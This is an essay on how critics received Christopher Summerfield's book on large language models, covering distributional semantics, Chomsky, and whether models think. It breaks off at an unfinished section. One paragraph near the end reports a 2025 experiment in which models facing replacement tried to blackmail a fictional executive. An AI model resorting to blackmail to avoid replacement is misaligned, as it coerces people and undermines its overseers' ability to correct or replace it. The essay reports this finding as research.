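# How critics received Christopher Summerfield's "These Strange New Minds"

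## The book, its author and the reviews it received

*These Strange New Minds: How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means* (2025) is a book for general readers about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its author, Christopher Summerfield, is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at the University of Oxford who has also worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company. Viking published the book in Britain on 6 March 2025 and in the United States five days later. Summerfield explains where the models came from and how they work, argues that in a sense they think, and considers the harm they might do. Most reviewers liked the book, some very much. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote the fullest critical reply. She enjoyed the book but was not persuaded that the models are minds.

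### Summerfield and his readers

Summerfield came to AI from studying people, and his Oxford group works on how humans learn and make decisions. In his University of Oxford staff profile, *Christopher Summerfield*, he describes using neural networks both as theories of human learning and as objects of study in their own right. He compares brains and machines throughout the book. His one previous book, *Natural General Intelligence* (2022), is an academic work on how understanding the brain might help people build AI. Penguin says in its biography of him, *Christopher Summerfield*, that he has published more than 100 peer-reviewed articles, reviews and chapters, and presents the new book as his first for general readers.

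Sources differ on who employed Summerfield, besides Oxford, when the book came out. Penguin's biography lists him as a current staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. The reviewer in Booklist's *Book Review* (2025), in the 1 March issue, calls him a "former researcher at Deepmind". The Oxford profile omits DeepMind and lists him as Research Director of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests new AI models for risks. He took up that post in January 2024, according to Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024), so Booklist is probably right and Penguin's biography out of date.

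Summerfield had worked for a company that builds language models and then joined a public body that checks them, which matters a little for the chapters on risk. The people selling the book used both facts. Penguin's New Zealand page for *These Strange New Minds* leads with the government post. NetGalley's page, for American reviewers looking for an advance copy, advertised an "insider look" from "an AI pioneer and neuroscientist".

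The British hardback ran to 384 pages and cost £22, and The Portobello Bookshop's *These Strange New Minds* dates the paperback to 26 February 2026. The time needed for publication is a difficulty for any book on AI. The reviewer in Reason's *A Cognitive Neuroscientist's Take on How AI Models Think* (2026) observes that a large publisher can take more than a year to turn a manuscript into a finished copy, and that Summerfield added a later afterword to say that the models already reasoned and conversed better than they had two years before. The American sales description still names Bard among the leading chatbots, though Google had renamed it Gemini a year before publication.

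### What a large language model is

A large language model is a neural network, a program loosely modeled on the brain. Its simulated neurons sit in layers, and each connection between them has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. The network's output for a given input depends on these weights. Before training, the weights are more or less random, so the output is gibberish.

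The network is trained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Tokens are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols. For example, in the sentence "The kettle has just boiled", the network receives the first four words and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives "boiled" one chance in a hundred. Since "boiled" is the word that follows, the training software works out whether raising or lowering each weight would make "boiled" more likely, and changes all the weights slightly in that direction. Then it moves on to the next token. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the text supplies the right answer each time.

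Engineers usually measure the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. The error is about 4.6 if that probability was 1%, about 0.7 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. The first and longest stage of training aims to lower the average error. Companies then train the model further, on examples and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. To write a response, the software picks a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats.

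This procedure includes no explicit rules of grammar, facts or logic. Mitchell, whose essay on the book appeared in the *Times Literary Supplement*, or TLS (2025), gives a short history of how it came to work so well. Deep neural networks (those with many layers) date from the 1970s, but researchers didn't have enough web data or fast enough parallel chips to train them properly until the 2010s. The transformer, a design particularly suited to sequences such as the words of a text, followed in 2017. Today's models have billions or trillions of weights, and Mitchell writes that even the engineers who build them struggle to explain exactly how they work. Much of the argument about the book is over how to describe a system whose simple training produces such unexpected abilities.

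### Six questions

The book has 43 chapters, most only a few pages long, in six parts. Each part's title is a question.

"How did we get here?" covers the history, from seventeenth-century ideas about thinking machines to today's deep networks, according to the description in Times Bookshop's *These Strange New Minds*. Booklist's reviewer found the linguist Noam Chomsky as much a part of the story as the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Near the start, Summerfield compares our situation to that of Wile E. Coyote, who has run off a cliff but not yet fallen. In a passage that introduces his interview in Nautilus' *AI Has Already Run Us Over the Cliff* (2025), he writes that the ground now behind us is "a world where humans alone generate knowledge". The first of his main conclusions is that machines now generate knowledge too. He explained to Nautilus that a system able to reason can put existing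 pieces of knowledge together in new ways.

In "What is a language model?" he discusses the topics of the last few paragraphs at greater length, with a good deal of linguistics, including distributional semantics, the theory that words' meanings can be derived from which words occur together.

Most of the argument was about the part titled "Do language models think?" Its chapters cover artificial awareness, the objection that a model is only arithmetic, and whether to presume that something that behaves as if it thinks really does ("duck") or to dismiss it as a mimic ("parrot"). Summerfield answers that language models do think in a sense, and that "they are minds, of sorts", though very unlike human ones.

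The fourth question, "What should a language model say?", is about truth, bias and politics. Summerfield summarized the problem in Publishers Weekly's *Where Does AI Go from Here?* (2024), an interview from the November before the book's publication. People disagree about what a model should tell them because they cannot agree on what is true. He wants AI to represent minority views without treating extreme and moderate positions as equals, and he concedes that every media outlet with a broad audience has this difficulty. AI may therefore split along political lines, as the press has done. He saw the beginnings of this in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to a "woke" ChatGPT.

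"What could a language model do?" moves from what models say to what they do, with some chapters on personalised chatbots and others on models that plan, use tools and carry out tasks for users. This part of the book is the most likely to date. A reviewer who read it in the autumn of 2024 concluded from it that assistants able to book trips and pay bills might be several years off. By the time Summerfield wrote the afterword, he was describing models that had become more "agentic", helping people get tasks done as well as answering their questions.

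The last part, "Are we all doomed?", opens with a dispute among people who fear AI, people who want it developed faster and people who think it is overhyped. Summerfield concludes that AI is unlikely to take over and destroy the world and more likely to worsen existing problems.

### The reviews

The first review, Publishers Weekly's *These Strange New Minds* (2024), is dated 31 October, more than four months before the book went on sale. It calls the book a "superlative study" and ranks it at the top of a crowded field. This is a trade review, a short notice for booksellers and librarians, who have to order books before publication and cannot read them all. Three other positive trade reviews followed. Booklist gave the book a starred review, which marks titles it especially recommends. Kirkus Reviews' *These Strange New Minds* describes it as clear and accessible. Library Journal's *These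 Strange New Minds* recommends it to libraries as "a key addition to collections", and the reviewer expects it to suit enthusiasts, professionals and curious readers.

Four trade reviewers agree that the book is readable and better than most of its rivals. That is decent evidence, because trade reviewers are independent of the publisher and see many similar books. Their reviews are much weaker evidence on whether its arguments are right, because each is only about a paragraph long and mostly summary. The Publishers Weekly reviewer reports Summerfield's view that human learning is essentially predictive, much like a language model's, and calls the argument "provocative" but doesn't discuss it further. Kirkus's reviewer gives Summerfield's answer on machine thinking in a single sentence, and neither reviewer had the space to test his claims.

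Reviews for the wider public appeared around the time of publication and afterwards. On 7 March, the American research journal Science published a one-page review by Michael Spezio (2025), of Scripps College in California. The Washington Post reviewed the book, as did James Denselow in the New York Journal of Books, in a piece also titled *These Strange New Minds*. In Britain, the novelist Joanna Kavenna reviewed it for the Literary Review in *The Machine Who Knew Too Much*. She was tired of experts who sounded "quite weird" or "quite evil", and was delighted to find one who was neither a utopian nor a prophet of doom. Reason's review, dated 10 April 2026, came more than a year after the hardback, when its readers could compare the book with a newer generation of models.

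Neither the Guardian nor the Financial Times seems to have reviewed the book, and the sentence that Penguin quotes from the New York Times describes its contents without evaluating them. Book Marks, a website that collects extracts from reviews, has five for the book. Three are from the trade press, so the site largely reflects the views of people writing for librarians and booksellers.

Mitchell's essay in the TLS, published on 16 May 2025, ran to two pages, which gave her room to quote Summerfield at length, set out his reasoning and say where she thinks it fails. She is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and knows the field well enough to notice scientific errors. She also wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), which competes with Summerfield's book for the same readers. Because she has a published position in the dispute,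 her disagreement should be judged by the arguments she gives for it. Her praise is in one way stronger evidence of the book's merit than the trade reviewers', because she rejects one of its central claims.

Endorsements are the weakest evidence of the book's quality, though they come from the most famous names. The American publisher, Penguin Random House, prints five on its page for the book, alongside extracts from reviews and a warm paragraph credited to IBM. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and runs Microsoft's AI division, calls it "a brilliant guide to the most important technology of our times". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and the author of *Human Compatible*, calls it "by far the best guide to a newly emerging species". Publishers ask for endorsements to sell books and don't print unfavourable ones, so readers would see high praise whether the book was superb or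 merely respectable. Suleyman also has a connection to Summerfield, who later worked at DeepMind.

Kavenna lists Russell among the experts who signed a 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Since both he and the head of a large AI business endorsed the book, it is probably not a polemic for either side. But an endorsement is a poor guide even to what a book contains. Russell's word "species" goes well beyond Summerfield's view, who told Nautilus that it is more useful to think of AI as a tool, a digital service that a technology company provides.

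Reviews are also less informative when quoted in sales copy. Publishers Weekly used "provocative" to describe one argument about human learning, but the Penguin Random House page puts the word first, followed by an ellipsis, so that it appears to describe the whole book. The publisher also quotes the Washington Post review at some length but omits the reviewer's complaint, included in the Book Marks extract, that Summerfield "glosses over some of the key arguments from AI critics". Other sites repeat the publisher's mix of reviews and endorsements. BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of These Strange New Minds by Christopher Summerfield*, a page for book clubs and other readers, lists five items under "Media Reviews", including the endorsements by Suleyman and Russell.

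## Praise for its explanation of how language models work

Reviewers agreed most about how well the book explains its subject. Booklist said that, of the recent popular-science books on AI, this one best explained to lay readers how engineers build and train these systems. Publishers Weekly ranked it above other AI primers and called its analysis "lucid". Library Journal said that Summerfield summarised AI concepts "without oversimplifying them". Kavenna also called the book's survey "lucid", and noted that it runs from Descartes's separation of mind and body to why even the brainiest chimps haven't written *Hamlet*. Mitchell, in the TLS, called the account of language models "intuitive".

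Most of this praise is rather general. The Washington Post's reviewer was more specific, and liked that Summerfield introduces today's models by explaining which earlier attempts failed and why. In the extract on Book Marks, the reviewer adds that this approach makes ChatGPT less mysterious and shows why it was such a breakthrough.

The opening chapters begin with an old dispute between rationalists, who think that knowledge comes from reasoning, and empiricists, who think that it comes from experience. Summerfield compares the rationalists' world to chess, where the rules fit on a page and the rest is hard thinking, and the empiricists' world to ice skating, which nobody learns from a textbook. For decades most AI researchers took the rationalist approach. Summerfield traces it from Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined a logical language in which a machine could calculate whether any statement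 was true, to George Boole, who reduced most reasoning to combinations of AND, OR and NOT. It led to the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote in the 1950s.

The General Problem Solver compared the present state of a problem with the desired state and looked for steps that would reduce the difference. In one of Summerfield's examples, three foxes and three chickens must cross a river in a boat that holds two animals, and the foxes must never outnumber the chickens on either bank. The program could solve this by working through 57 subgoals, but it could handle only fairly simple tasks, and Simon and Newell never got it to work on everyday problems. This history helps explain why people were surprised that a network with no rules of reasoning, trained on a great deal of text, did so much better.

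Summerfield covers the history quickly and makes at least one error, presenting Bertrand Russell, Alfred North Whitehead and Gottlob Frege as logical positivists. They were logicians whose work the positivists admired, and Frege published his system of predicate logic in 1879, decades before the movement existed. The error doesn't weaken the explanation of AI, and none of the four trade reviewers mentions it.

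Reviewers differed on how easy the book is to read. James Denselow, in the New York Journal of Books, wrote that it is "not always an easy read". He thought the subject matter was dense despite the jokes and pop culture, and that readers new to neuroscience or machine learning might struggle with some sections. The Washington Post's reviewer also found the book technical at times. By contrast, Booklist's reviewer thought it suited lay readers, Reason's described it as a book for them, and Library Journal's recommended it to anyone curious about the field.

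Both judgments can be right, since the trade reviewers were partly comparing the book with others on AI, and it could be clearer than those and still be hard. By the third chapter, Summerfield uses formal logic notation to say that all cats have tails and that Confucius is riding an ostrich. He translates each formula into words, so a patient beginner should be able to follow. Someone who only wants to know what ChatGPT does may wonder why the notation is necessary. Denselow's complaint is mild, and he recommends the book to readers "fascinated by the future of AI".

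### Meaning from context

Of Summerfield's explanations, Mitchell describes most fully the one about distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning can be derived from neighbouring words. The theory is much older than language models, and the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, trace it to work by Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. Firth's best-known remark is that you know a word by the company it keeps, and Summerfield has a chapter called "The company of words", followed by one called "Maps of meaning".

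Mitchell gives the example of the word "bill", which probably means part of a bird if "bird" and "beak" are nearby, or a request for money if "plumber" and "cost" are. According to the theory, such information is enough to place every word in a "semantic space", where words with similar meanings are close together.

An invented example shows how counting can produce such a space. Suppose someone collects 100 uses of each of several words and counts how many have "bird" nearby and how many have "cost" nearby. The two counts serve as each word's coordinates, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between any two words. "Beak" and "plumber" differ by 80 on one count and 60 on the other, so they are 100 apart (the square root of 80² + 60²).

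| Word (all figures invented, for illustration) | Uses near "bird" | Uses near "cost" | Distance from "beak" | Distance from "plumber" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beak | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| feather | 90 | 20 | 10 | 94 |
| plumber | 10 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| bill, all uses | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| bill, in sentences with "beak" | 80 | 10 | 10 | 92 |
| bill, in sentences with "plumber" | 20 | 70 | 92 | 10 |

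A language model places "feather" close to "beak" and far from "plumber", though nobody has given it definitions of these words. "Bill" has more than one meaning, so averaging all its uses puts it halfway between "beak" and "plumber", which is wrong for either meaning. Separating its uses by context gives "bill" one position near "beak" and another near "plumber".

A language model starts with a list of random numbers for each token rather than a table of counts. These numbers give the token's position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two, and training adjusts them along with the network's other weights. Tokens that appear in similar contexts call for similar predictions, so they tend to end up with similar numbers. When the model processes a sentence, each layer shifts the position of "bill" according to the words around it.

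A word's position in the model's space also carries information about grammar. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi (2024) points out in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that this position reflects how the word can combine with others in a sequence, as well as some of its meaning. Simple word counts would miss much of this, since they are the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

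Mitchell reports Summerfield's view that the abilities of language models are strong evidence for distributional semantics, and she agrees that the models have captured "something of the semantics of language". That seems right, because a model trained only on text can use "bill" correctly in both senses, so text must contain enough information to tell them apart. The argument over whether the models think is partly about whether there is more to meaning than this.

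### Did language models refute Chomsky?

Mitchell draws a much bolder conclusion about Noam Chomsky's theory of language. As she explains, Chomsky holds that language is unique to humans and that nobody could acquire it without universal grammar, an innate mental structure predisposed to learn syntax. Language models learned language entirely from data, with no structure engineered specifically for it. Mitchell therefore writes that their success has put "the final nail in the coffin" of the theory. She is skeptical elsewhere in the essay, but here she doesn't mention the objections that many linguists have to this conclusion.

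Chomsky made separate arguments about statistics and about children. In 1957 he contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse. Neither sentence was likely to have occurred in English before, so he thought any statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from the language, even though English speakers know at once that only the original is grammatical. He also argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar unless something innate limits the possibilities they consider. Linguists call this second argument the poverty of the stimulus.

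Language models have greatly weakened the argument about statistics, according to evidence that Futrell and Mahowald review. A sentence's overall probability is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" roughly 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the grammatical sentence uses rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in only one word. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. In one such test, GPT-2 favoured the correct verb every time for plural subjects and 79% of the time for singular ones. People choose the correct verb in about 85% of such sentences.

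A model might pass this test by copying patterns from its training text. In a 2025 experiment that Futrell and Mahowald describe, Ahuja and colleagues trained models on text in which the verb always came directly after its subject. The text contained no sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", so it also fit a rule that verbs agree with the noun just before them. The models still preferred "is" to "are" in such sentences. This is good evidence that a network can learn a grammatical rule from text without the rule being built in.

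Piantadosi thinks such results refute Chomsky's whole approach. He argues that language models learned grammar without the methods some linguists had insisted were necessary, and that this undermines strong claims that language is innate. Linguists began replying while his chapter was still a manuscript. In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir rejects his claim that the models are better theories of human language than linguists' own.

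The most serious objection is about how much text the models need. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) estimate that children hear at most about ten million tokens a year. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion, which would take a child 30,000 years to hear at that rate. Yet by about the age of three, children's sentences mostly follow the grammar of the language around them. Chomsky always argued that children learn language from very little input, and a system trained on ten thousand times as much as a three-year-old has heard doesn't refute that.

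Kodner and colleagues also deny that neural networks are blank slates. They cite an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks of several designs on the same small dataset, which fitted both a hierarchical rule (such as "the verb agrees with its subject") and a linear one (such as "the verb agrees with the noun before it"). Transformers apparently inferred the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, inferred the linear one, so the difference must have come from the networks' designs. Mitchell is right that nobody engineered language models specifically for grammar, but the transformer may suit it anyway. However, a general preference for hierarchical patterns need not be specific to language, as universal grammar is supposed to be.

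Both sides accept that a learner has to favour some hypotheses over others, because any set of examples fits countless rules. Kodner and colleagues conclude that children must choose from a restricted set of grammars, citing mathematical results showing that no learner can acquire every computable pattern from a feasible amount of data. Futrell and Mahowald reply that the restriction needn't be so strict. Very large networks can memorise all their training data, so theorists expected them to generalise badly. But they often generalise better than smaller ones, seemingly because training steers them towards simple patterns without ruling out complicated ones. Building grammatical structure into networks somewhat reduced the amount of text they needed, but left them far behind children. Children clearly have some advantage over language models, which may or may not be universal grammar.

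Chomsky goes further than most of his defenders. In a personal communication quoted in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), he maintains that we can in principle learn "nothing about language, language acquisition, human cognition, anything" from the models. This is hard to accept because he once argued that statistical models could not separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and their success at that task surely bears on that argument. Kodner and colleagues more modestly say that language models are about as informative on human language as airplanes are on how birds fly, though airplanes do show that flying doesn't require feathers.

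Mitchell's verdict is therefore too strong. Language models are a counterexample to the claim that nothing can learn grammar from text without a built-in grammar, but they don't settle how children learn it. In *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, Chesi (2025) reports that most contributors to a journal debate agreed with him that the models' success does not refute the generative paradigm, the research tradition that Chomsky founded. Futrell and Mahowald, who are much more enthusiastic about language models than Chomsky is, also deny that the models clearly support or refute any school of linguistics.

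Better evidence would come from models trained on about as much language as a child hears. Piantadosi expects such models to improve, while Kodner and colleagues doubt that well-funded laboratories will put much effort into them when adding data works so well. They also warn that models can pass some of the usual grammar tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the test sentences. Even a clear success might not end the argument, because Kodner and colleagues would credit it to useful biases in the model's design, which they regard as a form of universal grammar.

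## The dispute over whether language models think

A machine that has learned grammar and much of the meaning of words may still not think. Summerfield believes that language models think, in a sense, but writes in his introduction that their cognition is "still fundamentally unlike ours". Mitchell disagrees in the TLS, and no other prominent sceptic seems to have replied to the book at length.

### Summerfield's case

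People often object that a language model has never seen, touched or tasted anything it writes about. Summerfield used to think this was a serious obstacle. He told the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk that he had assumed nobody could know what a cat is just by reading about cats (Metacast, *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means*, 2025). He now calls the discovery that he was wrong perhaps the most astonishing in science this century.

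Summerfield describes two routes to meaning. We take the "high road" of language when we learn that the word "spider" goes with "web", and the "low road" of perception when we see an eight-legged creature sitting in a web. Most people use both, but a model trained only on text has only the high road. Mitchell quotes a passage in which Summerfield accepts that any thinking such a model does must be very different from ours.

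People rely on the high road, learning through language, more than they notice. Someone blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red, and that red is closer to orange than to blue. When Summerfield asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether sunflowers grow on the moon, it answered that the moon lacks the atmosphere, water and stable temperature that they need. Almost everyone knows this from language too, since few people have been to the moon. Many newer models also learn from images, as Summerfield acknowledged on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 637* (2026), so the objection that models learn only from language applies less widely than when he wrote the book.

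Another common objection is that the models merely predict the next word. Summerfield replies that human learning is also essentially predictive and works by the same sort of trial and error. According to the Publishers Weekly review, he concludes that human and AI knowledge are comparable.

This is a good answer to the claim that language models "merely" predict text. Engineers train the network to predict text, but doing it well may require other abilities. For example, Summerfield gave GPT-4 a sum that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a test for machines, 34,957 plus 70,764, and it correctly answered 105,721. Turing's paper gives the wrong answer, 105,621, so the model didn't copy its answer from there, though it might have copied somebody's correction. But there are about eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers, far too many for all their sums to appear in the training text, so a network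 that reliably predicts the answers must have learned some way of adding.

Summerfield said in the Metacast interview that people don't learn language as ChatGPT does. Each stage of a model's training starts from what the last one produced. Children don't inherit their parents' memories, but they inherit brains that evolution has predisposed to language. He therefore thinks it is unfair to compare how much text a model needs with how much speech a child needs. That seems reasonable, but it makes "the same sort of trial and error" a rather loose comparison.

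Summerfield also relies on brain recordings from monkeys and people, which show activity patterns resembling those in artificial networks. He thinks the simplest explanation is that brains and artificial networks use some of the same computational principles. Later research gives him some support. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* reports on a paper by researchers in Switzerland and the United States, who revisited earlier findings that activity in language models correlates strongly with activity in the brain's language network. However, people do most of their logic and arithmetic outside that network, so the resemblance is better evidence that the models process language somewhat as we do than that they think.

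Summerfield proposes the duck test, by which we should presume that something thinks if it behaves as though it does, and not invent abstruse reasons to deny it. This is a form of functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Brian Doherty, in his sympathetic review for Reason, quotes Summerfield's contrast between a model that multiplies "large matrices of numbers" and a brain that sends electrical signals through "an organic medium". Doherty takes Summerfield to mean that these different processes can produce results that we can't always tell apart. Summerfield writes that denying that the models think at all "requires a new and rather convoluted definition" of thinking.

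The more specific reason he gave Nautilus was that models can work through a problem step by step in ordinary language, and that this makes them more likely to solve it, as it does people. But he also said that human thinking has no clear definition, so people can insist that AI systems don't do it. If that is right, sceptics don't need a new definition, because none was ever agreed. His remark about convoluted definitions is too strong, though the behaviour he describes is still evidence of something like thinking.

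### The Eliza effect

Mitchell objects to the duck test mainly because people too readily credit fluent machines with understanding. This tendency is known as the Eliza effect, after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Eliza worked by filling in templates. If someone typed "I argued with my sister", it might reply "Tell me more about your sister", without any information about sisters or arguments. Even so, Mitchell writes, people who chatted with it often believed that it understood them deeply.

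People still tend to see minds in machines. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that the company's model LaMDA was sentient. Madeline Reinecke, writing on an Oxford ethics blog, argues that basic facts about human psychology may make this tendency irresistible. Roughly one in three chatbot users has thought their chatbot might be conscious, according to Stuff, a South African technology site, although most experts deny that it is.

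Summerfield accepts that people may well mistake a chatbot for a friend. In the Metacast interview, he discussed Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was actually watching for unconscious signals from its trainer. He said the models' test results are too good to dismiss in the same way.

He is right that the Eliza effect can't explain correct answers. A user's feeling of being understood doesn't help a model solve simultaneous equations. But Clever Hans gave correct answers too, and investigators found out how only by using questioners who didn't know the answers themselves. Language models need similar checks, using problems that they can't have seen in training and that contain no accidental clues. A model that passes has some ability to reason, which Eliza never had. There is no comparable check for feelings, because a model trained on human writing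 will produce sentences about loneliness whether or not it is ever lonely. Mitchell's objection is therefore a strong reason not to believe a chatbot about its emotions, but a fairly weak reason to deny that it reasons.

### Does a library know its books?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to call a language model any kind of agent. They class it as a cultural technology, a tool for storing and passing on what people know. The best-known statement of this view is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. The paper appeared in *Science* two days after the book's American publication and doesn't discuss the book.

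A market price, for example, summarises a great deal of information about production and demand, most of which no single buyer or seller knows, but nobody concludes that the market has a mind. In the same way, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues think we imagine an agent behind the chatbot because we take in information easily through stories about characters. Shalizi (2025) wrote on his website that the models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He and Farrell held to this position a year later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* and called it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

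Mitchell uses this view to dispute Summerfield's claim that each major model knows vastly more than any human alive. She writes that it would be strange to say the same of the Library of Congress, or to say that it "understands the meaning of its books". Summerfield slightly helps her case when he calls the models "vast repositories of human knowledge", since that phrase also describes a library.

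But a library can't answer a question. A reader who wants to know about sunflowers on the moon must find a book about plants and a book about the moon, and then do the thinking. A language model does that last step itself. Farrell and colleagues accept that the models can reorganise information in ways a library catalogue can't, so they compare them to markets and bureaucracies. These are better comparisons, but a market can't translate a poem, prove a theorem and find the mistake in a computer program on request. Calling all of this retrieval uses the word about as loosely as Summerfield uses "mind".

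Farrell and colleagues also argue that people perceive and act on a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and invent new goals, while the models have "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply generate text. This is harder to defend now than it was in early 2025, because models often write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else. That is at least a limited way of acting on the world and learning from the result.

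### Could a machine think, and do these?

Summerfield uses "equivalentists" for people who see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't think, and "exceptionalists" for those who believe that humans, or perhaps living things generally, have something that machines must always lack. Mitchell thinks he conflates the question of whether any machine could ever think with the question of whether today's language models do. She says he unfairly labels people who doubt only the models as exceptionalists.

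She is right, and Farrell and colleagues are a good example. They see "no reason, in principle" why an artificial system couldn't one day discover truths as people do, since human brains already do so. By Summerfield's definition that makes them equivalentists, yet they flatly deny that current models are intelligent agents.

In the Metacast interview, a month after Mitchell's essay, Summerfield called her review generous. He also said that his distinction was "a cartoon" of two extremes, with a range of views between them. That is a fair defence of a simplification in a popular book. However, he then said that refusing to describe models as reasoning was ideological, the product of "a sort of radical humanism". In the book he compares this refusal to the Catholic Church's rejection of the idea that the Earth goes round the sun. He did mention people who say that the models just aren't very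 good at reasoning, and replied that this was already hard to defend in 2023. The models have improved so much since then that he clearly has the stronger case. But a sceptic who doesn't think humans are special can accept every test result and still doubt that the system has beliefs or goals.

Such doubts can be investigated, at least in part. On the Mindscape episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argued that the models' cognition is more human-like than we suppose, drawing on evidence from methods that cognitive scientists use to study people. He may be wrong, but an argument like his could change the mind of someone who doubts only today's models.

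Mitchell's criticism may overlap with the Washington Post's. The extract on Book Marks says the book passes over some of the AI critics' key arguments, "fair-minded as Summerfield strives to seem", but doesn't say which, so the complaint is hard to assess. The book can't have ignored critics altogether, since it has chapters on artificial awareness and on the objection that a model is only arithmetic. The missing arguments might include the view that models are cultural technologies, which Gopnik had put forward before the paper in Science.

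### Why the words matter

Mitchell argues that describing a language model as a mind or as a library affects how the law treats it. A mind that reads a book and thinks about it doesn't infringe copyright, she writes, whereas a library that hosts illegally copied books does.

About a month after her essay, the American judge William Alsup used both comparisons in one ruling. He likened Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer, and found that training them on books was fair use. But he held that the company had no right to the pirated copies it kept in a central library. The metaphor may well influence a judge, but the ruling on pirated copies depended on what the company did, not on whether its models were minds.

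Mitchell also thinks that the choice of words affects what people expect from a chatbot, including whether they could have a romance with one. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental support for this. Summerfield worries about the same thing. He said in the Metacast interview that two of the world's hundred most visited websites offer AI companions, and that these don't have to be very good because people so readily treat them as persons.

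Summerfield's advice in Nautilus to think of AI as a tool seems at odds with the title of his book, *These Strange New Minds*. He reconciles the two by treating functionalism as a claim about information processing. If a system reasons like a human, he calls it reasoning, but he doesn't think this gives it a human's moral status or makes our relationships with it like those we have with people.

The position is consistent, but the book's title gives a misleading impression of it. A cognitive scientist may be able to use "mind" to mean only a way of processing information, but most people who see the word on a cover will think of somebody with feelings and wishes, which is the confusion that worries Mitchell. Summerfield himself uses "strange new minds" in his first chapter for the sentient machines of novels and films, before he applies it to language models.

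### What is missing from the models

Mitchell and Summerfield agree that language models use language about as well as people do, that they are very unlike us in other ways, and that we tend to read too much into them. They disagree about how much like us something has to be before we should call it a mind. Summerfield thinks processing information in a similar way is enough. Mitchell objects that ChatGPT arguably has no sense of self, motivations, memory of its own experiences, feelings or survival imperatives.

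Her list is better evidence against calling the models minds than against saying that they think. People with severe amnesia can still follow an argument, and solving an equation doesn't obviously require a will to live.

Some items on the list also describe current models less well than others. "No memory" is no longer quite right. ChatGPT now remembers things from users' past conversations, as Mitja Kara notes in a post for the Technical University of Munich. The software saves information and adds it to the text the model receives, without changing the network's weights, which is more like consulting a diary than remembering.

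Motivation is a similar case. Models that work as agents can pursue a goal for hours and change their approach when something fails. But usually a user supplies the goal, and the model doesn't look for another when it finishes.

Some models have also behaved in ways that look like self-preservation. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email, where they found that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many tried to blackmail him. This is weak evidence of a survival instinct, because the models may only have been continuing a familiar kind of story, but Mitchell's claim now needs more defence than it did.

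Her point about the self has held up better. A chatbot can keep up a consistent character, but companies train it to do so, and the same network may hold thousands of conversations at once. It is hard to say what the chatbot's personal identity would consist of.

On whether AI has feelings, Mitchell quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who says an AI tool is "dark inside". According to the Publishers Weekly review, Summerfield thinks language models are unlikely ever to be sentient because they have no physical sensations. He was less definite in his interview with Publishers Weekly, saying that we will never know. He added that it won't matter in the end, because we will treat humanlike AI "as if" it were sentient, just as we do each other. This is hard to accept, because if a model could suffer, that would matter a great deal to the model, whatever its users believed.

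## How readers took its account of AI's dangers

Most of the dangers in the book would be just as serious if language models had no minds. In late 2024 Summerfield told Publishers Weekly that the worst harms so far were financial fraud and intimate image abuse, including deepfake pornography and sexual images of children. Looking further ahead, he worried less about a single system running out of control than about the effects of many systems interacting. He also feared that personalised models would make people dependent on them. He finished the book at the end of 2023, and in the Metacast interview a year and a half later he said, with some pride, that his worries hadn't changed.

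### When AI systems deal with each other

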